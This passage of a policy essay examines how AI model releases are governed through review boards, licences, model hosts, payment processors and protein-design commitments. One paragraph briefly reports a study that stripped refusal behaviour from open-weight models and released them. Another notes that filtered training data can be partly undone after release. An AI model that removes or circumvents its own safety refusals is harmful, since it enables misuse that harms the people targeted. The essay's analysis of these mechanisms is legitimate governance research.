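In May 2022, Liang and colleagues proposed a board that would deal with model release directly. They wanted to build on the experience of ESR and the NeurIPS ethics reviewers. Their "foundation models review board" would consider access to large, general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks, and would work as follows:

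1. A developer announces which models are available and what research on them it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, with the goals of the research, the kind of access needed and a plan for managing the risks.
3. At least three reviewers from the board, including the developer, assess the proposal and may question the researcher.
4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the request, and the developer makes the final decision.
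5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The board would include people from universities, companies and civil society, with expertise in both the technology and its social effects. Liang and colleagues worried that the public wouldn't trust a board dominated by developers, but they also thought a board without any developers might achieve little and lose touch with reality.

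The proposed board would decide each case by its particular researcher, purpose, model and timing, rather than start with a general rule about which models are safe to release. Norms would emerge from a series of these decisions, much as case law does. This is a sensible way to begin when nobody agrees on a threshold. It also requires enough cases, published in enough detail, for other people to learn from them, so the proposal makes transparency the default.

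A developer could overrule the board, but the public would know that it had. Liang and colleagues expected the discussion to persuade some developers not to do so. Most companies would probably have refused to take part without the power to overrule the board, since it could not compel them to join.

The larger weakness is that the process starts only when a developer invites proposals. In 2022 Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models, and the board could have helped outside researchers study those models safely. But a developer that plans to put its weights online has no reason to invite proposals, because nobody will need its permission. The board would therefore have applied more to closed models than to open ones, even though one of the two reasons Liang and colleagues gave for wanting shared norms was that a single developer could release something dangerous.

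It is unclear whether anyone set up the board. The proposal named no members, budget or starting date. Others made the decisions in the disputes that followed. A month after the proposal, Hugging Face alone decided whether to host GPT-4chan. OpenAI set its own standard when it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025.

Boards inside companies offer some evidence of how a review board for model release might work. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, report that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They suggest that a company's board could review each model release, as an IRB reviews each study, and note that the board's effect would depend partly on whether its decisions were binding.

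Other companies' boards have fared badly. Google closed its external advisory council a week after announcing it, amid objections to some of the members. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Public resignation is about the strongest sanction available to members of an advisory board, and they can use it only once. If a developer had already published a model's weights, resignations from a release board would also come too late to prevent the release.

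### A veto through licences

Sahoo and colleagues want institutions to have a veto over how others use research. They are mainly worried about military use and mass surveillance. Universities would write the veto into the contracts under which they share their research. For example, a company licensing a university's facial recognition system would agree not to use it for mass surveillance of vulnerable groups without the university's approval. The company would report each year where it was using the system and allow inspections. If it broke the agreement, it could lose the licence and have to pay damages.

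A committee would decide whether to approve such contracts. In one example, it has eight members, including two community representatives with full voting rights, and needs five votes to veto a contract. Researchers could appeal, and the committee would reconsider each veto every year. If the committee doesn't decide on a defence grant within 30 days, the grant is automatically approved, so delay alone would be enough for a university to accept the money.

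The proposal is frank about many of its difficulties:

- Universities might lose licensing income, and researchers might resent the restrictions.
- Checking how licensees use a system takes staff and money, and licensees in other countries fall under other laws.
- Institutions could set up committees that satisfy a funder's conditions without stopping anything.
- Governments or other powerful groups could capture a committee and use it to suppress research they dislike.
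- People can lie about their intentions, or copy a model from a hosting site and share it somewhere else.

To guard against capture, Sahoo and colleagues would limit the veto to the transfer and deployment of research, leaving inquiry and publication free. That distinction works for a licence negotiated with one company, but not for open weights, because publishing the file also transfers it to everybody. They don't settle whether an upload counts as publication or transfer, and one of their sample grant conditions even requires committee review before publication.

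Their detailed procedures are less strict about public uploads than about private contracts. A deployment contract would go to the committee, which could refuse it. For an upload to a public repository, the authors would attach conditions of use in a form that software can read, and the hosting site would control access and keep records. The procedures don't have the committee decide whether the upload should happen, even though an upload, unlike a contract, cannot be reversed.

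Sahoo and colleagues compare these download records with the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium, but download records are less reliable. Taking uranium from a store leaves less of it to count, whereas copying a model from a colleague's disk leaves the original in place and creates no entry in the site's records.

### The five tests

| | IRB | Zurich committee | ESR | Proposed review board | Proposed veto |
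|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | Detailed for human subjects, none for release | Three written recommendations | Name the risks and reduce them, with no threshold for release | To emerge from individual cases | A list of forbidden uses, mostly military or surveillance |
| Detection | Plans filed in advance, and continuing review | Plans reviewed in advance, but the breach came to light afterwards | Statements filed before funding | Only what applicants and developers submit | Reports, inspections and download records |
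| Judge | The board | The committee, as adviser | The panel advises and the funder decides | The board advises and the developer decides | A committee, subject to appeal |
| Sanction | No study | None of its own | No grant | No access for the researcher, publicity for the developer | Loss of the licence, damages or loss of funding |
| Reach | Research on people at institutions under the Common Rule | Researchers in one faculty | Applicants to participating programmes | Developers who volunteer, and researchers who apply to them | Institutions that adopt it, and licensees who sign |

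An IRB does best on the middle three tests, but only for studies of people. The proposed veto has heavier penalties on paper, but no one can know whether institutions would impose them until institutions adopt it. ESR is the only body in the table that has spent several years reviewing AI projects for their effects on society, and it has done so without the power to refuse a grant by itself.

ESR's reach is limited partly by design. Bernstein and colleagues answer the concern about academic freedom by saying that researchers can always seek money elsewhere. That option is a good protection against a mistaken panel, but it also lets a team avoid the panel by finding another funder.

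Changing the Common Rule would extend review much further than copying ESR one university at a time, because institutions with federal money for research on people already have IRBs. Congress or the agencies would have to extend the boards' remit to studies of algorithms and lift the restriction on considering long-range effects. The boards would then need people who understand AI models, and Sahoo and colleagues note that some lack the money and expertise for their existing work. A company that trains a model with its own money could still release it without IRB review.

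## Model hosts, licences and payment companies

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 without needing an ethics board's permission, but it tried to limit who received the weights. Researchers at universities, public agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply for them if they accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on 4chan. Meta then had to rely on the websites hosting copies to remove them.

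A website that hosts models can delete a file without going to court or getting the uploader's consent. Some of these websites depend on card payment processors, which can refuse to serve them.

### What Meta could do after the leak

Meta had approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop. The leaked link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from each other, so there was no central server for Meta to get shut down. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta sent takedown requests.

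The hosts that received those requests complied quickly. On 20 March, Meta wrote to GitHub alleging that one repository and all or most of the copies made from it infringed Meta's rights. By the next day, GitHub (2023) had applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Vice reported that Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned users not to upload the weights.

Before the leak, the licence let Meta turn applicants away and bind the researchers it approved. Afterwards, it helped Meta tell hosts that the copies were unauthorised. But it did not bind people who downloaded the torrent, because they had never agreed to it.

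Meta's copyright claim may also have been weak. Lemley and Henderson argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that model weights are probably functional objects that copyright doesn't protect. GitHub didn't have to settle that question before acting. A host that ignores a valid copyright notice can become liable itself, so it is safer to remove the file first. The uploader can object by filing a counter-notice, but Gorwa and Veale point out in *Moderating model marketplaces* (2023) that American law requires people who file one to identify themselves, which an anonymous uploader may not want to do.

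### Licences that forbid particular uses

LLaMA's first licence mainly limited who could get the model and whether they could use it commercially. Other developers let anyone download a model but forbid certain uses. The best-known licences of this kind are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). Contractor, McDuff and colleagues promoted the approach in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) as a way to make responsible use "legally enforceable".

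In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. Almost all the licences prohibit discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Some go further. The licence for the language model BLOOM, for example, forbids using it to predict whether someone will commit a crime, which the petitioners against Springer had objected to. The researchers also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences, and found that they wanted to share their work but worried about how it would be used. Without such licences, a small team with no lawyers might have had to choose between releasing a model unconditionally and not releasing it at all.

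| Date | Models on Hugging Face with RAIL licences | Share of all licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | About 79,000 | 12% |

The 2025 percentage comes from *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), which puts the number of licensed models at almost 650,000. The paper describes adoption as growing. The number of models had grown, but the share had halved since January 2024. It may have fallen further than the table suggests, because the 2025 study seems to count a broader group of licences. Some developers had dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions.

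Normally only the model's developer could sue over a breach of its licence. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude made with the model is not a party to that licence. If Lemley and Henderson are right about copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract law, and someone who got the model file from a friend may have no contract with the developer.

McDuff and colleagues reported that no court had tested these clauses as of May 2025, and called the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". If a developer did discover a violation, it would still have to pay for a lawsuit over a model it had given away.

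A licence can still influence people who take it seriously. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) modified several open-weight models so that they no longer refused harmful requests, and released many of them. It withheld its versions of Google's Gemma-2-27B because Google's terms forbid attempts to get around safety filters, but somebody else had already put a similar version on Hugging Face.

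### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

A host can enforce a licence without suing anyone. Hugging Face's list of restricted content has included material that violates "an applicable License", so the company can remove a model that breaks its developer's terms.

The company had few rules at first. Its May 2021 terms let it remove anything "at our sole discretion", and it had no content policy that covered GPT-4chan when it blocked the model in 2022. In June 2023 it adopted a single list of restricted content for comments, data and models. The list included sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, malicious code and content that "harms others".

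ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, has a copy of Hugging Face's policy from May 2026. Restricted content is "subject to immediate action". The company may moderate other content as the technology changes, treating consent as "a core value". Uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. The company can suspend accounts, and uploaders can email complaints to its legal department. The policy gives uploaders a better idea of what to expect than Kilcher had, though a phrase like "harms others" still leaves the company to decide most hard cases.

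Hugging Face's guidance on flagged models also lists sanctions short of removal: making a high-risk model less visible, asking the owner to make it private, and putting a gate in front of it. A gate makes it easier to show that users agreed to a licence, but Gorwa and Veale found that model hosts did not verify the contact details users gave, and thought such gates could amount to "friction theatre". *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* used a gate that approved everyone automatically, and acknowledged that it recorded who asked for the weights without limiting who could get them.

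Anyone can report a model, but doing so opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Other people can then contribute evidence and see how the company responds. This works badly for someone who has just found a model built to make nude images of her, because her report draws attention to it.

Studies have found gaps in how Hugging Face applies its rules. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics reported that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes without any attempt to bypass safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). A letter to Delangue from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cites a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, which are apps on Hugging Face's site. Only 3% showed evidence of checking their outputs, and none checked the prompts or images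 users submitted.

The results for Spaces are more damaging than similar results for downloaded models would be, because Hugging Face could require an app on its own site to filter requests but can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers.

### Civitai before the ban

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, opened in November 2022. Users could browse models by sample pictures, which made it easier to use than Hugging Face. Many of the models were LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an existing image model a new subject or style. Making a LoRA of a real person could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

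*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. In a smaller sample from Civitai and Hugging Face that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of the roughly 2,000 models of real people depicted women.

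The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how many of the models were used for pornography. But many of the tags and descriptions advertised that use, and the researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

Civitai had a rule against showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context", but it applied to the pictures on the site, not to what a model could produce after someone downloaded it. An uploader could illustrate a model with an innocent portrait, and users could then make nudes with the model on their own computers. Hugging Face's rule was stricter because it prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown.

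| Hand-labelled sample, December 2024 | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 10,191 | 5,158 |
| Models of real people | 1,884 (18%) | 197 (4%) |

The stricter rule may explain some of the difference, but the two sites also attracted different users, and Hawkins and colleagues selected models from each site in slightly different ways. They thought Hugging Face was mostly reacting to complaints, because nearly 200 models that probably broke its rule were still online.

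Civitai could enforce a rule when it chose to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models made for photorealistic pictures of minors. A few accounts produced many of the celebrity models, and one user uploaded 975, so banning repeat offenders might have prevented many of these uploads.

### Payment companies force a change

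Journalists had criticised Civitai since at least 2023, but the number of new celebrity models kept rising, reaching almost 2,400 in December 2024. Civitai changed its policy when it was about to lose its ability to take card payments.

In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content under pressure from payment companies. It also stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. LA Weekly reported that the site's card payment processor still decided to stop serving it from 23 May because the processor was uncomfortable with explicit AI content.

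On 22 May Civitai announced a ban on all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said Civitai had to finish the removals that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also cited new laws in America and Europe. The laws may have influenced the payment companies too, but the payment deadline best explains why Civitai acted that week.

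The condition from the petitions, C < p × L, explains the result well. Civitai stood to lose its card income (L), and p was close to one because its existing processor had already set a date to stop processing payments. Removing thousands of popular models (C) hurt the site, but less than losing the money to run it would have.

The same pressure has almost no effect on a person who shares models for free. Civitai users could tip each other in a virtual currency, and Hawkins and colleagues put the total tips for all the celebrity models at about $1,500, which is roughly one cent for every hundred downloads. Some makers may have earned money in other ways, but few can have made the models for the tips.

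### Where the models went

When Civitai banned the models, it gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Hugging Face's written rules were stricter than Civitai's.

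Many users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art too restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities in July 2025 because of pressure from payment companies, and that it called the change temporary. Payment companies could thus put pressure on each site the models moved to, which Civitai could not do.

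Payment companies could not follow users to 4chan in the same way. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief spike there in July and August 2025 in posts about tools for making fake intimate images, and suggested that Civitai's ban had displaced people. Tensor.Art's restrictions fit the timing at least as well, since they came in July and Civitai's came in May. In either case, the spike is evidence that people moved to 4chan, but it does not prove that they did.

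*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a 4chan community that shares such models. Almost all (98.7%) came through a single archive site, where 99.6% of the models had originally been on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original host had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them. The study concludes that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. That is sensible, but hosts can stop only the models they recognise as harmful, and uploaders disguise what their models are for.

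Civitai's ban did not clear the site, probably in part because uploaders disguise their models. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a May 2026 search of several hosts for coded terms often associated with intimate fakes suggested that Civitai in particular still had a substantial number of such models. This is only a rough indication, because a coded name doesn't prove what a model does.

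The ban probably still put off some casual users. How much harm this prevented is unknown, because the studies count models and forum posts, not the fake images people made before and after the ban.

### Companies as judges of research

Hugging Face's executives and card processors can make a model hard to find for reasons unrelated to safety, though neither researchers nor the public elected them. In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. Staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". 404 Media noted that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Hugging Face later said that the rightsholder had requested the removal, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure led to the request. The case shows that a licence meant to prevent misuse can be used to justify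 suppressing satire.

Researchers have a similar complaint about GitHub. In 2021 it removed code that showed how to exploit four flaws in Microsoft's email software. Hackers were already using the flaws, and security researchers normally publish such code once a fix exists. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so it appeared to be suppressing research on its owner's product.

Defenders of hosts can reply that somebody has to decide what goes on a website, and that leaving everything up is also a decision, which favours the least cautious uploader. Hosts can also consult researchers about their rules. After the protests in 2021, GitHub published a draft, took comments and adopted a narrower version aimed at people using its servers to deliver attacks. Researchers who dislike a host's final decision can take their work elsewhere.

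This reply is reasonable for hosts but much weaker for payment companies. After its processor withdrew, Civitai looked for specialist partners, who made demands of their own. Its users had no part in those conversations. Payment companies have also applied their standards inconsistently. Stripe refused to serve the adult industry while processing payments for sites that produced non-consensual AI pornography, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. The processor that left Civitai objected to explicit AI content, which is different from objecting to the use of someone's face without consent, though in this case both objections applied to many of the same models. A payment company could just as easily object to a model that researchers consider valuable, and the researchers would have no obvious way to appeal.

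Published rules, public records of removals and a right of appeal would partly answer the objection. Hugging Face already has some version of all three, but its record of the Xi request was redacted until journalists asked about it.

### The five tests

| Test | RAIL licence | Hugging Face | Payment companies and Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | A list of forbidden uses | A published policy with wide discretion | Demands made in private, which Civitai turned into a public ban |
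| Detection | Very poor once people have the file | Mostly complaints, and often late | The business is easy to inspect, disguised models are not |
| Judge | A court, but none had ruled by May 2025 | The company | The payment company |
| Sanction | A lawsuit by the developer | Less visibility, a gate, removal or suspension | Loss of card payments |
| Reach | People who accepted the terms | One website | Businesses that need card payments |

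Hosts are well placed to prevent a release, since they receive the file before the public does. Hugging Face mostly lets people publish first and deals with complaints afterwards, because checking every upload in advance would be slow and expensive. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a narrower check, requiring anyone who uploads a model of a real person to provide evidence of consent. That would suit LoRAs of celebrities, where the host only needs to know whose face it is, but it would not help with a general-purpose language model, whose dangers a host could find only by testing it.

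A small developer whose account is suspended could lose their audience and their reputation on the site. A large company could put the weights on its own servers and send people there, so Hugging Face could do little to stop it from releasing a model.

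## Protein design: a research field writes its own commitments

In protein design, the researchers who build the models wrote rules for themselves, whereas Hugging Face and the payment companies imposed rules on people who upload models. Proteins carry out most functions in living cells, and AI models can help design new ones for medicines, vaccines and industrial enzymes. Someone could also misuse these models to design a toxin or alter a virus. In March 2024, more than 100 senior scientists published ten promises meant to prevent such misuse.

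The list, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design* (Carter, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), grew out of a summit at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design in October 2023. Ten people prepared the text, but only two of them, Jeffrey Gray of Johns Hopkins University and Alexander Rives of New York University, signed it. Five of the others are on a separate list of supporters, which also includes biosecurity specialists and the head of a company that makes DNA.

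By April 2025, 186 researchers from 23 countries had signed the commitments. More than half listed American affiliations, 16 British and six Chinese. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker. GeekWire noted that nobody from Google DeepMind, which built the protein-folding model AlphaFold, was among the early signatories, but two DeepMind researchers had signed by April 2025. Everyone signed as an individual. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, a signature does not imply that the signatory's institution endorses the statement, so the signatures do not commit any university or company.

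### Ten promises, and who could check them

| Signatories promise to | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| 1. Do research that benefits society, and avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | Very little, since it depends on the researcher's own forecast |
| 2. Support the response to disease outbreaks | Public projects |
| 3. Buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | Whether a supplier claims to screen, but not where a laboratory shops |
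| 4. Support better DNA screening | Published work |
| 5. Evaluate their design software, and find and reduce all meaningful risks | Only what the developer reports |
| 6. Support better methods of evaluation | Published work |
| 7. Review risks at regular, secure meetings | At most, that a meeting took place |
| 8. Report concerning research practices | Little, unless a report becomes public |
| 9. Communicate the benefits and risks of their research | Yes, by reading the paper that comes with a model |
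| 10. Revise the commitments and share them with newcomers | Revisions, but not what supervisors tell their students |

The third and fifth promises matter most for risky models. The third relies on the fact that a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anybody until someone makes it, and a laboratory normally does that by ordering DNA that encodes the protein. The supplier can check the order against databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, look into the customer, and refuse to ship. Unlike hate speech from a language model, harm from a designed protein may therefore still be preventable after the model's weights become public.

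The fifth promise is about release. Carter and colleagues suggest that developers keep it by evaluating a model beforehand, resolving any meaningful risks, and limiting the release if they can't. They want developers to assess the weights, data and methods separately and count only the risk each adds to existing risks, which is Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk approach. But they don't define "meaningful", so each signatory decides alone which risks qualify, starting from a presumption of openness. The text also warns against using risk as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science", which addresses the suspicion OpenAI faced in 2019.

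A signatory who breaks a commitment faces no stated penalty, though colleagues who found out might think less of them. The commitments are voluntary, and signatories are to carry them out "in ways that are appropriate for them". The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* refers to "obligations" to report concerning practices and buy screened DNA. But it names no office to hear a complaint that a signatory skipped an evaluation, and it has no procedure for removing signatories.

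### What ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

Two prominent models show what the fifth promise can mean in practice. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, designs proteins to match a partial description of their sequence, structure or function. The company released the weights of a small version for non-commercial use. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses from the training set for safety, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

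Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, works with whole genomes. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi.

In both cases the omission had the intended effect. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, and that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting which changes to human viruses would leave them functional. Later tests found that such omissions can be partly undone once a model's weights are public.

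Leaving the data out can also make a model less useful for designing vaccines, and signatories promised to help the world respond to outbreaks. The second and fifth promises are therefore in tension, and the text doesn't specify which takes priority.

The commitments may not explain these omissions, because the same concern about risk could have led people both to sign the list and to filter their data. Rives, who helped draft the commitments, was an author on the ESM3 paper, and Patrick Hsu and Brian Hie, two of the leading authors on the Evo 2 paper, are signatories too. There is good evidence, however, that the commitments shaped what EvolutionaryScale wrote. The company published a framework for responsible development, "inspired by" the history of the field and new principles. Its promise to communicate the benefits and risks of research repeats the ninth commitment word for word, and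 it also promised to evaluate its models' risks before public deployment.

### How many other models have safeguards

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* gives a much less encouraging picture of the rest of the field. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, listed 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. It used language models to screen about 34,000 candidate papers and extract each biology model's details. Researchers then checked by hand every model reported to have a safeguard.

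| | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard, all models | 3.2% |
| Any documented safeguard, leading general-purpose language models | 95% |
| Any documented safeguard, all other models | 1.4% |
| Risk assessment before release, all models | 2.5% |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release, all models | 2.3% |

The 1.4% is about 17 models, and about six of those had filtered their training data, so ESM3 and Evo 2 are rare exceptions. Of all the models, 58% came with open code for running them and 23% had open weights.

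Many biology models need no safeguard, so the 3.2% figure looks worse than it is. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 state-of-the-art tools, which rated 13 as high concern and another 15 as worth a closer look. About half fell into neither group. Only 3% of the models came with a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous capabilities, which is harder to excuse because a developer has to evaluate a model to know that it is harmless.

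Some developers may have run evaluations without disclosing them. More importantly, most of the developers had presumably never signed the commitments, and Epoch AI did not compare signatories with other developers. Because the signatories' names are public, anyone could make that comparison to test whether the commitments work.

An earlier Epoch survey, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. Its sample favoured frontier models, so the two surveys can't be compared precisely, but there is no sign that safeguards became common after March 2024.

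### Proposals to control the data

If developers seldom filter hazardous data themselves, someone else could restrict access to it. Biological models depend heavily on data. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect them to keep needing large datasets, and Epoch AI thinks data limits their progress more than computing power does.

In February 2025 scientists met at Asilomar in California, 50 years after a famous conference there on genetic engineering. They drew up "entreaties", or public appeals, each of which needed the endorsement of at least 10% of participants, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. More than 100 researchers endorsed an entreaty supporting data controls to keep people from using AI for purposes such as developing bioweapons.

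A year later, twelve authors set out a specific scheme in the *Science* paper *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). The hundred researchers had endorsed the general appeal, so their signatures should not be counted as support for this scheme.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose sorting data on pathogens into five levels according to how much each type might help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data would fall in the lowest level and stay completely open. At the next level, providers would keep records of who used the data. At the top two levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure computing environment, and staff would check anything taken out.

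The most important rule for model release is that a team training a model on the most hazardous data inside such an environment could not take the raw weights away. The team would never have a file to upload, so preventing release would not depend on persuading it. None of the university boards or conferences in the earlier cases had that kind of control.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent board to write the rules. The board would have deadlines for its decisions and a right of appeal, to avoid delays like those at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, whose committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data. The rules would also cover private companies. Restrictions would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, so that scientists could share data quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues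 also argue that controlling the riskiest data would reduce worries about releasing models openly.

The scheme's main assumption, which its authors acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities come from closely related data. Even without the kinds of data the scheme protects most strictly, some models can already predict how well a virus will fare. If models get better at generalising from ordinary data, the levels will need revision. The scheme also covers only newly created data, and the authors concede that it will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

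In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra of RAND suggested a similar approach, in which large public projects would produce the data needed to cure diseases and tiered access would limit the riskiest datasets to legitimate scientists. Axios cautioned that restricting public data may slow science down.

### What happened after Asilomar in 1975

The organisers of the 2025 meeting chose the location because biologists had agreed there in 1975 on how to resume their suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Leading geneticists then worked with an expert NIH panel to turn the agreement into guidelines, which any institution that wanted NIH grants had to follow. If the agreement had stayed informal, it could have faded as competition grew.

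Genetic engineering continued to develop under the Asilomar guidelines. Genetically engineered microbes now make insulin, and in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) tells readers who use it to be grateful for both genetic engineering and Asilomar.

In 1975, a grant condition reached most of the people it needed to reach. Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of biotechnology, points out that private companies were rare in the field then and are everywhere now. The NIH guidelines still bind only institutions that take NIH money, so a privately funded start-up can ignore them, just as a company training its own language model can ignore Stanford's grant-funded ethics review.

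The scientists of 1975 had also agreed on fairly definite precautions, which protein designers have not yet done. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of researchers who develop protein-design software, told the US standards agency NIST that it did not expect the field to agree on the most effective way to reduce risk. A funder can't easily enforce a rule that researchers haven't settled.

Others have asked funders to step in anyway. In NTI's *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks*, experts ask life-science funders to consider safety when they award grants. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.) The *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a January 2025 meeting that built on the commitments, also made recommendations to funders. These recommendations don't constrain researchers until funders act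 on them.

### Who makes suppliers screen DNA

For the promise to buy screened DNA, funders did act. They had begun before the protein designers made it.

DNA suppliers started a joint screening scheme in 2009, and the US health department issued recommendations in 2010 and again in 2023, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). All of this was voluntary. In October 2023, the month of the protein design summit, an executive order began to make screening a condition of federal funding. The resulting framework would require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared their compliance, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) explained to customers. White House officials had attended the summit. The scientists and the funder acted at about the same time, unlike at Asilomar, where the funder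 followed the scientists.

A customer could look for a supplier's declaration on the supplier's website. On its *Sequence screening* page, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron attests that it complies with the framework and promises an update if that changes. But such declarations are self-reported. The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* argues that a regulation without audits or consequences is a voluntary guideline.

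But the Trump administration dropped the framework in 2025 and promised something more enforceable, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Part of the old standard seems to have survived. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) warned on 2 October 2026 that from 13 October suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. This matters for protein design because AI can produce proteins unlike any in nature. The government had promised to publish guidance on applying the standard before the deadline but had not yet done so.

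A new screening policy was in the news by 23 November, according to a summary carried by Newsroom America. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the system as workable for federally funded science and calls for Congress to extend it to everyone else. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require federal agencies to act on screening, and the House has a narrower bill.

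The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also asked for mandatory screening, in a June 2026 letter. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei agree for once* says two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised it. As ChinaTalk notes, the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers, and AI developers could go on releasing whatever they liked. The request could still be right even though it asks little of its signatories. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, the text of the letter, grants that evidence about how much AI now contributes to biological threats is "genuinely mixed" but argues that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI.

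Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that if the United States required screening of any supplier selling there, foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. This is the same pressure that payment companies put on Civitai, and it has the same limit, since a supplier with no American customers has no American sales to lose. According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China.

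One DNA supplier that ignores the rules can undo much of the others' work. The Institute for Progress' *How to secure the DNA supply chain* counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

### The five tests

The promise to buy screened DNA is fairly clear because DNA suppliers have an industry standard for screening, but the promise to evaluate models remains unclear as long as each signatory may decide which risks are meaningful. Two careful protein designers could examine the same model, and one could publish the weights while the other withheld them, without either breaking a promise.

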